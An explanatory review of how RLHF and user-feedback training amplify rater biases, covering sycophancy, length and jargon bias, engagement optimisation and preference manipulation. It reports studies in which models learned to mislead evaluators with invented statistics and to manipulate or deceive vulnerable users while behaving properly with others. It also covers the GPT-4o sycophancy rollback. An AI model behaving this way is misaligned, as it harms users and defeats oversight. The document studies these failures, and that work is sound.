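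Workers giving overall ratings were paid £0.30 a pair, which allows less than a minute and a half for each. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the workers who rejected padding had about four minutes for each judgement, were paid $15 an hour, and had to justify their choice in writing. Perhaps they resisted length because they had time to read and had to give a reason. But neither study varied the time or the pay, and the two differ in too many other ways to settle this.

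The task itself can change what people notice. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores were more closely linked to errors when workers had to check for errors first than when they only gave a score. This was true for almost every category of error.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They propose a method for auditing this hypothesis but do not report a measured effect, and their numbers are illustrative. For instance, if a fifth of all judgements came from raters under stress, and stress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall rate of choosing comforting answers would rise by 3 points.

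Hiring more raters would not remove that shift if the new ones worked under the same conditions. It might not even make the estimate much more precise, because people who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may drift together. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The number of independent raters who would give equally precise results is

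$$\frac{1000}{1 + (200 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 48$$

Evidence of such strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reports describe low pay, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little mental-health support. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Some may do both kinds of work, and prompts about abuse or self-harm can reach preference raters directly. But preference datasets usually omit how long a rater had been working, what they had read and when they last took a break. With that information, researchers could check whether the same person's choices drift during a shift. If those choices stayed stable, the hypothesis would lose much of its support.

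Even raters who aren't tired can be unreliable, because they may have no settled opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the context, especially on questions of value. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These raters' answers leaned in a particular direction, since random mistakes would have left the averages roughly unchanged.

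## How training picks up these cues and strengthens them

Raters tend to favour some cues, such as lists, and dislike others, such as obvious padding. These preferences affect the trained system only if the reward model reflects them in its scores and optimization then acts on the differences in score. The optimization step is easier to work out exactly, because its effect on any behaviour follows from the scores and the starting model.

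### How optimization multiplies a small lean

In the usual RLHF objective, $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues write that price as $1/\beta$ instead. With their $\beta$, which all the examples below use, a larger number means more optimization pressure. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

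where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the starting model's probability for each answer $y$. The best possible solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r(y)}\right]$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, that grows with its score, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that nothing does better, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

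$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta\right)$$

The first term does not depend on what the system does. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$.

Now take any behaviour, and let $g(y)$ be 1 for answers that display it and 0 for all others. After training, the share of answers that display it is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the original share gives

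$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that answers with the behaviour have a higher average weight than answers without it. This can happen even if nobody deliberately rewards the behaviour.

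The raters in the earlier example pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which gives long answers $\ln 1.5$ extra points. Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers are long, that all long answers have the same score, that all short ones do too, and that $\beta = 5$. A long answer then has $e^{5 \ln 1.5} = 1.5^5$, or about 7.6, times the weight of a short one. This raises the odds of a long answer from 30 to 70, or 0.43, to about 3.25, so about 76% of the trained system's answers are long.

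The result depends heavily on the pressure, $\beta$. With the same raters and starting model, the share of long answers would be 39% at $\beta = 1$, 49% at $\beta = 2$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$. It passes the raters' 60% at about $\beta = 3.1$. So a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the system even if the reward model measures that preference perfectly.

The starting model also matters. If only 1% of its answers had been long, the same factor of 7.6 would have raised the share to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. They argue that a model confident in its knowledge will rarely go along with a user's false claim, so optimization has little agreement to multiply.

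Developers can also optimize for the score without further training by having the model write $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$N$ selection. This method uses only the ranking of the answers, so in the example it no longer matters how strongly raters favored long answers. The winner is long whenever at least one of the $N$ answers is long, which happens with probability $1 - 0.7^N$. With four answers, the probability is 76%, and it would be the same if raters had picked the longer answer only 51% of the time.

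Real scores also vary among long answers and among short ones, so the direction of the change can depend on the pressure. Weak pressure favors the group with the higher average score, while strong pressure favors the group with the highest individual scores. Suppose a user has made a false claim. Every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while nine in ten answers that correct the user score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so weak pressure makes agreement more common. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.3, the few excellent corrections gain enough weight to make agreement rarer. A few agreeing answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect. A developer therefore can't reliably predict the effect of heavy optimization by comparing average scores.

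### When a majority for agreement is not enough

The scores themselves come from comparisons. To find out when these favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing answers with each other has no bearing on whether agreement scores higher than correction. Their measure of bias averages the log-odds of a win for agreement over all mixed pairs:

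$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, $B$ equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Weak optimization then makes agreement more common if $B$ is positive and less common if it is negative.

Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons and still produce a negative $B$, because averaging log-odds gives lopsided results more weight. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mildly agreeable and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of all mixed comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for a 60% chance and −4.6 for a 1% chance, so their weighted average, $B$, is about −0.09.

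The raters' disgust at flattery gives less protection than it might seem to, because it would teach the system to flatter less obviously. In this example, agreement becomes rarer only while $\beta$ is below about 0.1. Beyond that, optimization has largely removed the fawning answers and keeps making the mildly agreeable ones more common. At $\beta = 5$ the odds of agreement are almost seven times what they were.

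$B$ measures a preference for whatever the user has claimed, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. Balancing a dataset politically would therefore not remove the bias.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes cause much of the bias, it should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, than when somebody else does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

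The Bradley-Terry model also won't always fit, because people's choices can be inconsistent in ways that no single set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which $B$ is positive but the fitted scores favour correction. They also prove that a large enough bias still produces a gap in the same direction, provided the fitting errors are small and no mixed comparison is close to certain.

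### A test on suggested wrong answers

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have such gaps. They used factual questions in which the user pressured the system, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer or by asking "Are you sure?" after its first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. They had a model generate 128 answers to each prompt, with instructions to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models scored the answers.

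Correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three reward models, though the largest is more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The gap predicted how best-of-$N$ selection would affect sycophancy. As $N$ grew, selection chose sycophantic answers more often where the average score favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. These answers came from a different model than those used to measure the gap, so the gap was not specific to the original answers. This second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

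The experiment supports the third premise of the inheritance argument better than the second. Selecting answers by a score that favours agreement produced more agreement, as expected. But the researchers did not measure the preferences of the people whose comparisons trained the reward models, so the experiment cannot show that the gaps came from those preferences. Style may also explain some of the gap, because answers written to support a user may be warmer or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models are also small by commercial standards.

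### Cues that the raters did not favour

To compare reward models' scores with people's preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues used four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, to score the pairs of answers that the paid workers had judged. The team had rewritten these pairs to differ mainly in one cue.

The workers chose the longer version in about a third of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For both jargon and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones), the models disagreed with the majority of workers on more than half of the pairs. They disagreed least on structure, at about 15% of pairs.

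The researchers also calculated the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between each cue and the verdicts. Averaged over five cues (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), it was −0.12 for people, who were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a cue, and +0.36 for a reward model, which was considerably more likely to choose one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as magnifying subtle patterns in the training data. That is plausible for some cues, but "inherit" is misleading if it suggests that the model acquires a preference its raters already have, because magnifying a preference against a cue doesn't turn it into a preference for that cue.

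A reward model could come to favour something that people dislike, such as jargon. In the training data, raters chose answers with jargon slightly more often, but workers mostly rejected jargon when the researchers isolated it. The original raters may have been choosing expertise. A reward model only has the text and the result of each comparison. If jargon often accompanies expertise and is easier to detect, the model can predict the raters' choices fairly well by rewarding jargon. The prediction fails once optimization produces jargon without expertise.

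The raters in that case made no mistake, so asking them to think longer would change nothing. The preference for lists is different, because the workers chose lists even when little else differed. A reward model that favours lists is reproducing a preference they really have, whether or not they would keep it on reflection. Both cases satisfy the second premise, since the cue gets extra points in each, but only the preference for lists satisfies the first, that people judge by the cue itself. The inheritance argument therefore covers only some of the ways cues get into a reward model.

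One weakness of the comparison is that the workers who judged the isolated pairs were not the people whose choices trained the reward models, and the original raters may have liked jargon more. The small number of pairs also makes the workers' verdicts noisy. And the reward models started as language models trained on large amounts of text, which could have given them some of their bias toward jargon before they were trained on any comparisons.

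For flattery, by contrast, the reward models and the workers each favoured the more agreeable answer about half the time, though their choices often differed on individual pairs. Three general-purpose AI models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favoured it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. On these pairs, the AI judges would therefore have introduced a bias that the human raters lacked. Shapira and colleagues, however, see their own analysis as support for replacing human feedback with rules or AI oversight, because that would avoid passing on raters' biases.

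### When a cue and a value fit the choices equally well

Jargon and expertise often go together, but not always, so enough data could in principle separate them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what AI models do when the data give no way to tell a cue from a value. The paper gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and those doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learns from these choices might recommend family doctors rather than doctors in any specialty who explain things well.

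The benchmark deliberately sets up such coincidences. It pairs 11 values, such as justice, avoiding harm and tradition, with superficial features such as formal or informal language. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user, who might always pick a formal option that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. It must then predict the user's choice between an informal option that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

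Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored 0.30 on average, meaning they predicted about 70% of the time that the user would stick with the superficial feature. Every model scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the reasoning focused on the superficial features. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Results also varied by value, and the models followed tradition about half the time.

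A low score is not necessarily an error, because the user's past choices fit both explanations equally well and some people do care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one, and they suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. To check that the values were recognizable in the options, they told human participants which value a user held, and the participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. The models in the main test had to infer the value themselves, so 91% is not a human score on the same task.

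The benchmark also involved no training. The models read the choices in a prompt and made a prediction, so the result is only indirect evidence about what a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, all nine had a strong tendency to explain choices by their most visible feature, which would make a model more likely to confuse jargon with expertise.

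### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system that has learned what persuades a reward model also persuades people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they asked people to check a system's work before and after RLHF.

In one task, the system answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model built for this task. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, the system wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Training rewarded a program only if it passed the two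 easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

RLHF barely changed how often the system was right, but people approved its work more often. They also accepted more of its mistakes, as measured on questions that the system got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Mistakes accepted before RLHF | Mistakes accepted after RLHF |
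|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The work became harder to check after RLHF, though the evaluators were no less careful. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Before training, the system's answers sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, including statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its faulty programs were more tangled, so the students evaluating them relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed all of the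 evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier program had failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised the training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the system received only about the first tenth of a typical passage during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that excerpt. Neither reward model received any of the passage. The system could therefore seldom work out the right option, and the reward model could only score arguments on whether they sounded right. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the resulting systems each favoured one option, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

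They then gave both the system and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had the system reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, since human evaluators also work with incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this.

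Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three set-ups, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. For the programming tasks, they found a smaller defect, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, but did not rerun the training. The evaluators in the original study did accept more mistakes, so the result still holds for those particular systems. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally make sure that the system had the text it was answering questions about.

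The covariance formula explains both results on the passages. Without the passage, a reward model can hardly score answers higher for being correct, so its scores mostly depend on how convincing an argument sounds, and optimization makes arguments more convincing. When the reward model had the passage, it could also score correct answers higher, and training made them more common.

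## Learning from clicks, ratings and time spent

In the studies described so far, people judged answers because a researcher or developer had asked them to. Companies also learn from people's ordinary use of a product. Users click, scroll, press a thumbs-up button or close the app, and most of them are not trying to teach the system anything.

### What a user's signal records

A paid rater follows written instructions to compare two answers to somebody else's question and has no stake in the reply, whereas a user asks about her own knee or marriage and usually gets only one answer. She may press thumbs up seconds after reading it, before she has tried the advice. If she doesn't rate it, the only record is how long she stayed and whether she came back.

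A user's own reaction is in some ways better evidence than a rater's, because she knows things about her situation that the rater doesn't and she is the person the system is meant to help. But her stake in the answer also makes her easier to flatter than the workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, who read replies to opinions that were not their own.

The company then decides which of a user's actions count. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone who read one useful tweet and put her phone away satisfied would have done almost none of these things.

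Public votes are biased in their own ways. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu and Quora and the forum site Reddit, ranking each only against other answers to the same question. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and more strikingly phrased, and if anything slightly less explicit in their reasoning. When the team asked language models to write for higher engagement, the models instead added evidence and step-by-step justification. Votes also depend on who sees an answer. Ranking within a question adjusts for differences in question popularity, but an answer that appears early or near the top still has an advantage.

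### When impulse keeps the session going

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) introduce a model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. In the model, they deliberately assume a well-intentioned platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

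In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as short videos, and two parts of her decide whether she continues. The deliberative part, "system 2", gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while she is still interested. For each item, she also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability $q$, and otherwise she has had enough. If system 2 alone decided, she would leave as soon as she had had enough.

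The user's impulsive part, "system 1", reacts faster. Each item appeals to it with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. When an item does appeal to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

Her session therefore has two phases. She stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. Once she has had enough, impulse carries her into one more item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$, and so on, which adds up to $p/(1-p)$ unwanted items. Each of these costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

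$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Suppose that $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, so that she would like to watch ten videos on average. The platform now makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Moreishness ($p$) | Videos watched | Net benefit to the user |
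|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fifth, time spent rises by half while her benefit falls to nothing. In the last row she has quit the app. A platform that maximized session length would choose the fifth row, just before she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

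The platform could have made its videos better instead. If she stayed interested for 15 videos on average ($q = 14/15$) and nothing appealed to impulse, she would again watch 15, but her benefit would be 7.5. The average session would be 15 videos either way, so the platform could not tell from session length alone which change it had made.

Tempting content is often more enjoyable too. Let the average value rise with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. Her benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero just below $p = 0.9$, where she watches about 18.6 videos. Increasing from 10 videos to 11 helps her, but any further increase hurts her. So not all engagement is harmful, and the same feature, such as autoplay, can help with some content and hurt with other content.

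The model assumes that the considered self is right. Someone who planned to watch for ten minutes but stayed for thirty because she was laughing might not regret it, yet the model would still count the extra twenty as a loss. It also assumes, optimistically, that she can predict how a typical session will turn out and will stay away if it would leave her worse off. A user who keeps expecting tonight to be better than last night could keep coming back indefinitely and be worse off for it.

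### What it costs a user to steer

A user who knows she is easily tempted could try to train the system by refusing what she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she would have to look for this to be worthwhile.

In one of his examples, a person wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens longer when the singer comes on, so a system that maximizes listening time would favor the singer. She decides on reflection whether to accept a suggestion, but how long she then listens depends on impulse. If she refuses the singer, she gets nothing from that round, but the system starts to offer calm music.

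Let calm music be worth $r_b$ to her in each round and the singer $r_a$, where $r_b$ is larger. When most other users' habits favour the singer, refusing pays only if she takes into account more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

rounds. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, that is five rounds. If the singer is worth 9, it is ten. Steering therefore demands the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, because she gives up a lot now for a small gain later. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she accepts the singer every time. When enough users share her tastes, the system is easier to tip and she can manage with less.

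A "not interested" button would help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and the nuisance of a click counts as 1. By Shirali's formula, the threshold then falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. She can use the click to show the system what kind of listener she is, so she no longer has to show this entirely by going without music.

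Shirali assumes that the user knows what each option is worth to her and the system interprets her behaviour correctly. Both assumptions are optimistic, particularly for a chatbot. He mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going with emotionally validating replies while delaying the client's progress. A client who can't tell validation from progress would not know which replies to refuse.

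### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real ranking algorithm departs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The second set provided a comparison, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

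Participants saw the two sets mixed together, without knowing which was which, and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it. They also described the author's emotions and their own. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary):

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see similar tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
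| Wanted to see similar tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

Across all topics, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so the study doesn't support the idea that engagement ranking generally shows people what they don't want. On politics, however, the algorithm picked tweets that people wanted less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend longer on the site.

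Participants answered right after reading each tweet, so their answers are stated preferences and may not be what they would endorse on reflection. The answers were also not especially high-minded, since ranking tweets by them would have reduced hostility toward the reader's own side but left hostility toward the other side about the same.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also compared the two sets at a single point in time, which could understate the differences. Authors may already have learned to write what the algorithm promotes, and people come to follow accounts it has shown them. But the effects on readers may fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram which found that ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

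### OpenAI's thumbs-up signal

Chatbot users can press a button to rate a reply as good or bad, which gives developers a more deliberate signal than lingering. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

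The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the main reward gives an agreeable reply 1 point less than a frank one, while the thumbs signal gives it 2 points more. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the agreeable reply's total advantage is $-1 + 2w$. Raising $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore switches training from discouraging agreement to encouraging it, even if the main reward stays the same.

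Users' approval also played a part in the decision to release the update. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision. A preference for agreeable replies could thus have influenced both the model's training and OpenAI's evaluation of it.

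OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own mistake. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The company promised to block future releases over problems of this kind, even if the A/B tests look good.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often train models on synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, as well as on human feedback. Human feedback remains central, so what users approve of still matters.

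### Which conversations users approve of

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four authors. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

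Severe problems were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common one, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe problems were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

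To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

In some conversations, the user's own words indicated that harm had actually occurred, and approval depended on the type of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average. Those who had acted against their own values, or accepted a moral judgement that was not really theirs, gave far fewer, often because they already regretted it. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore reflect regret, but only if users feel it before they click, and users who never discover that a belief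 is false won't regret adopting it.

These figures don't prove that users prefer the harmful replies. Each click applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who come for reassurance may also be more likely to press thumbs up whatever reply they get. An AI model did the classifying, and over 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

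Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude then generated 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected among them using the reward model's scores. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. So the reward model did not strongly favour these replies, even though users' raw clicks had shown approval of them, but it did not reliably protect against them either.

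### How a system changes the preferences it learns from

So far, the user's preferences have stayed fixed, but the system may also change them. Suppose the rater who compared 3/8 with 2/5 uses a chatbot at home to help her child with fractions, and it always gives long, confident explanations. After a few months, a one-line answer looks careless to her and she marks it down. The developer trains the next model on clicks like hers. These clicks favour length more strongly than those used to train the first model, partly because the first model changed what users prefer.

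This loop can arise without anyone intending it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of psychology to argue that we should expect it, because people form many of their preferences through experience. After a difficult choice, for example, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. Even asking people what they want can affect their answer.

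In the Claude data, something similar happened within single conversations. Where there was a risk of false beliefs, users usually looked for confirmation, got it, and built a larger claim on it. A loop that runs from one model to the next is much harder to establish. The share of problematic conversations in the thumbs data rose over the year, especially after May 2025. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to rate conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

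A system that plans ahead can have a reason to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modify the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions to allow for this. In the standard model, one fixed reward function $R$ scores every step. In theirs, the person has a state of mind $\theta$, which includes beliefs, moods and preferences, and the system's actions can alter it. If the person scores each step by the state of mind they are in at that moment, the system maximizes

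$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the system's action and $H$ the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. Over two steps the total is zero. Over three it is +100, and it grows with every further step, so a system that maximizes the score over three or more steps will convert him. It will do this even without a separate goal of promoting conspiracy theories or changing Bob, because his state of mind is one more part of the environment that affects the score.

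Making the system more short-sighted would remove this particular incentive, because over a single step the conspiracy theory brings only a loss. Carroll and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, because a short horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use, such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

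This makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are affected, someone who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has about a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of finding no affected users. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using AI judges to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

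The researchers created the vulnerable users, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. It is also more about a weakness users already had than a change in what they want. It is useful because it shows that training will find a small group of people who reward bad behaviour, even though nearly everyone else would reject it.

### Whose standpoint should count

If a system changes what someone wants, they may disagree with their earlier self about whether it served them well. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it for fast food. In one version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been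 horrified.

Judging a system by what people think after it has influenced them would justify any manipulation that works well enough. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad to hold his theories, but that doesn't show that the system was right to convert him. Adding up his satisfaction moment by moment has the same flaw, because that calculation is what led the system to convert him.

Going by a user's initial preferences protects Bob, but it can keep other people from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. The system would encourage those habits, though he might have come to question them. And if Bob had already believed in conspiracies when the system first learned his preferences, it would act to keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives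 for a system whose users can change. Each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran propose to evaluate how a person's preferences develop over time instead of choosing the preferences of one moment. They want the changes to be coherent, free of manipulation, based on accurate beliefs and endorsed on reflection. These criteria describe good influence well. Schools, for instance, shape what children care about, and few people object to that in itself. But the disagreement remains, because someone still has to endorse the changes, and the earlier and later Alice would give different answers.

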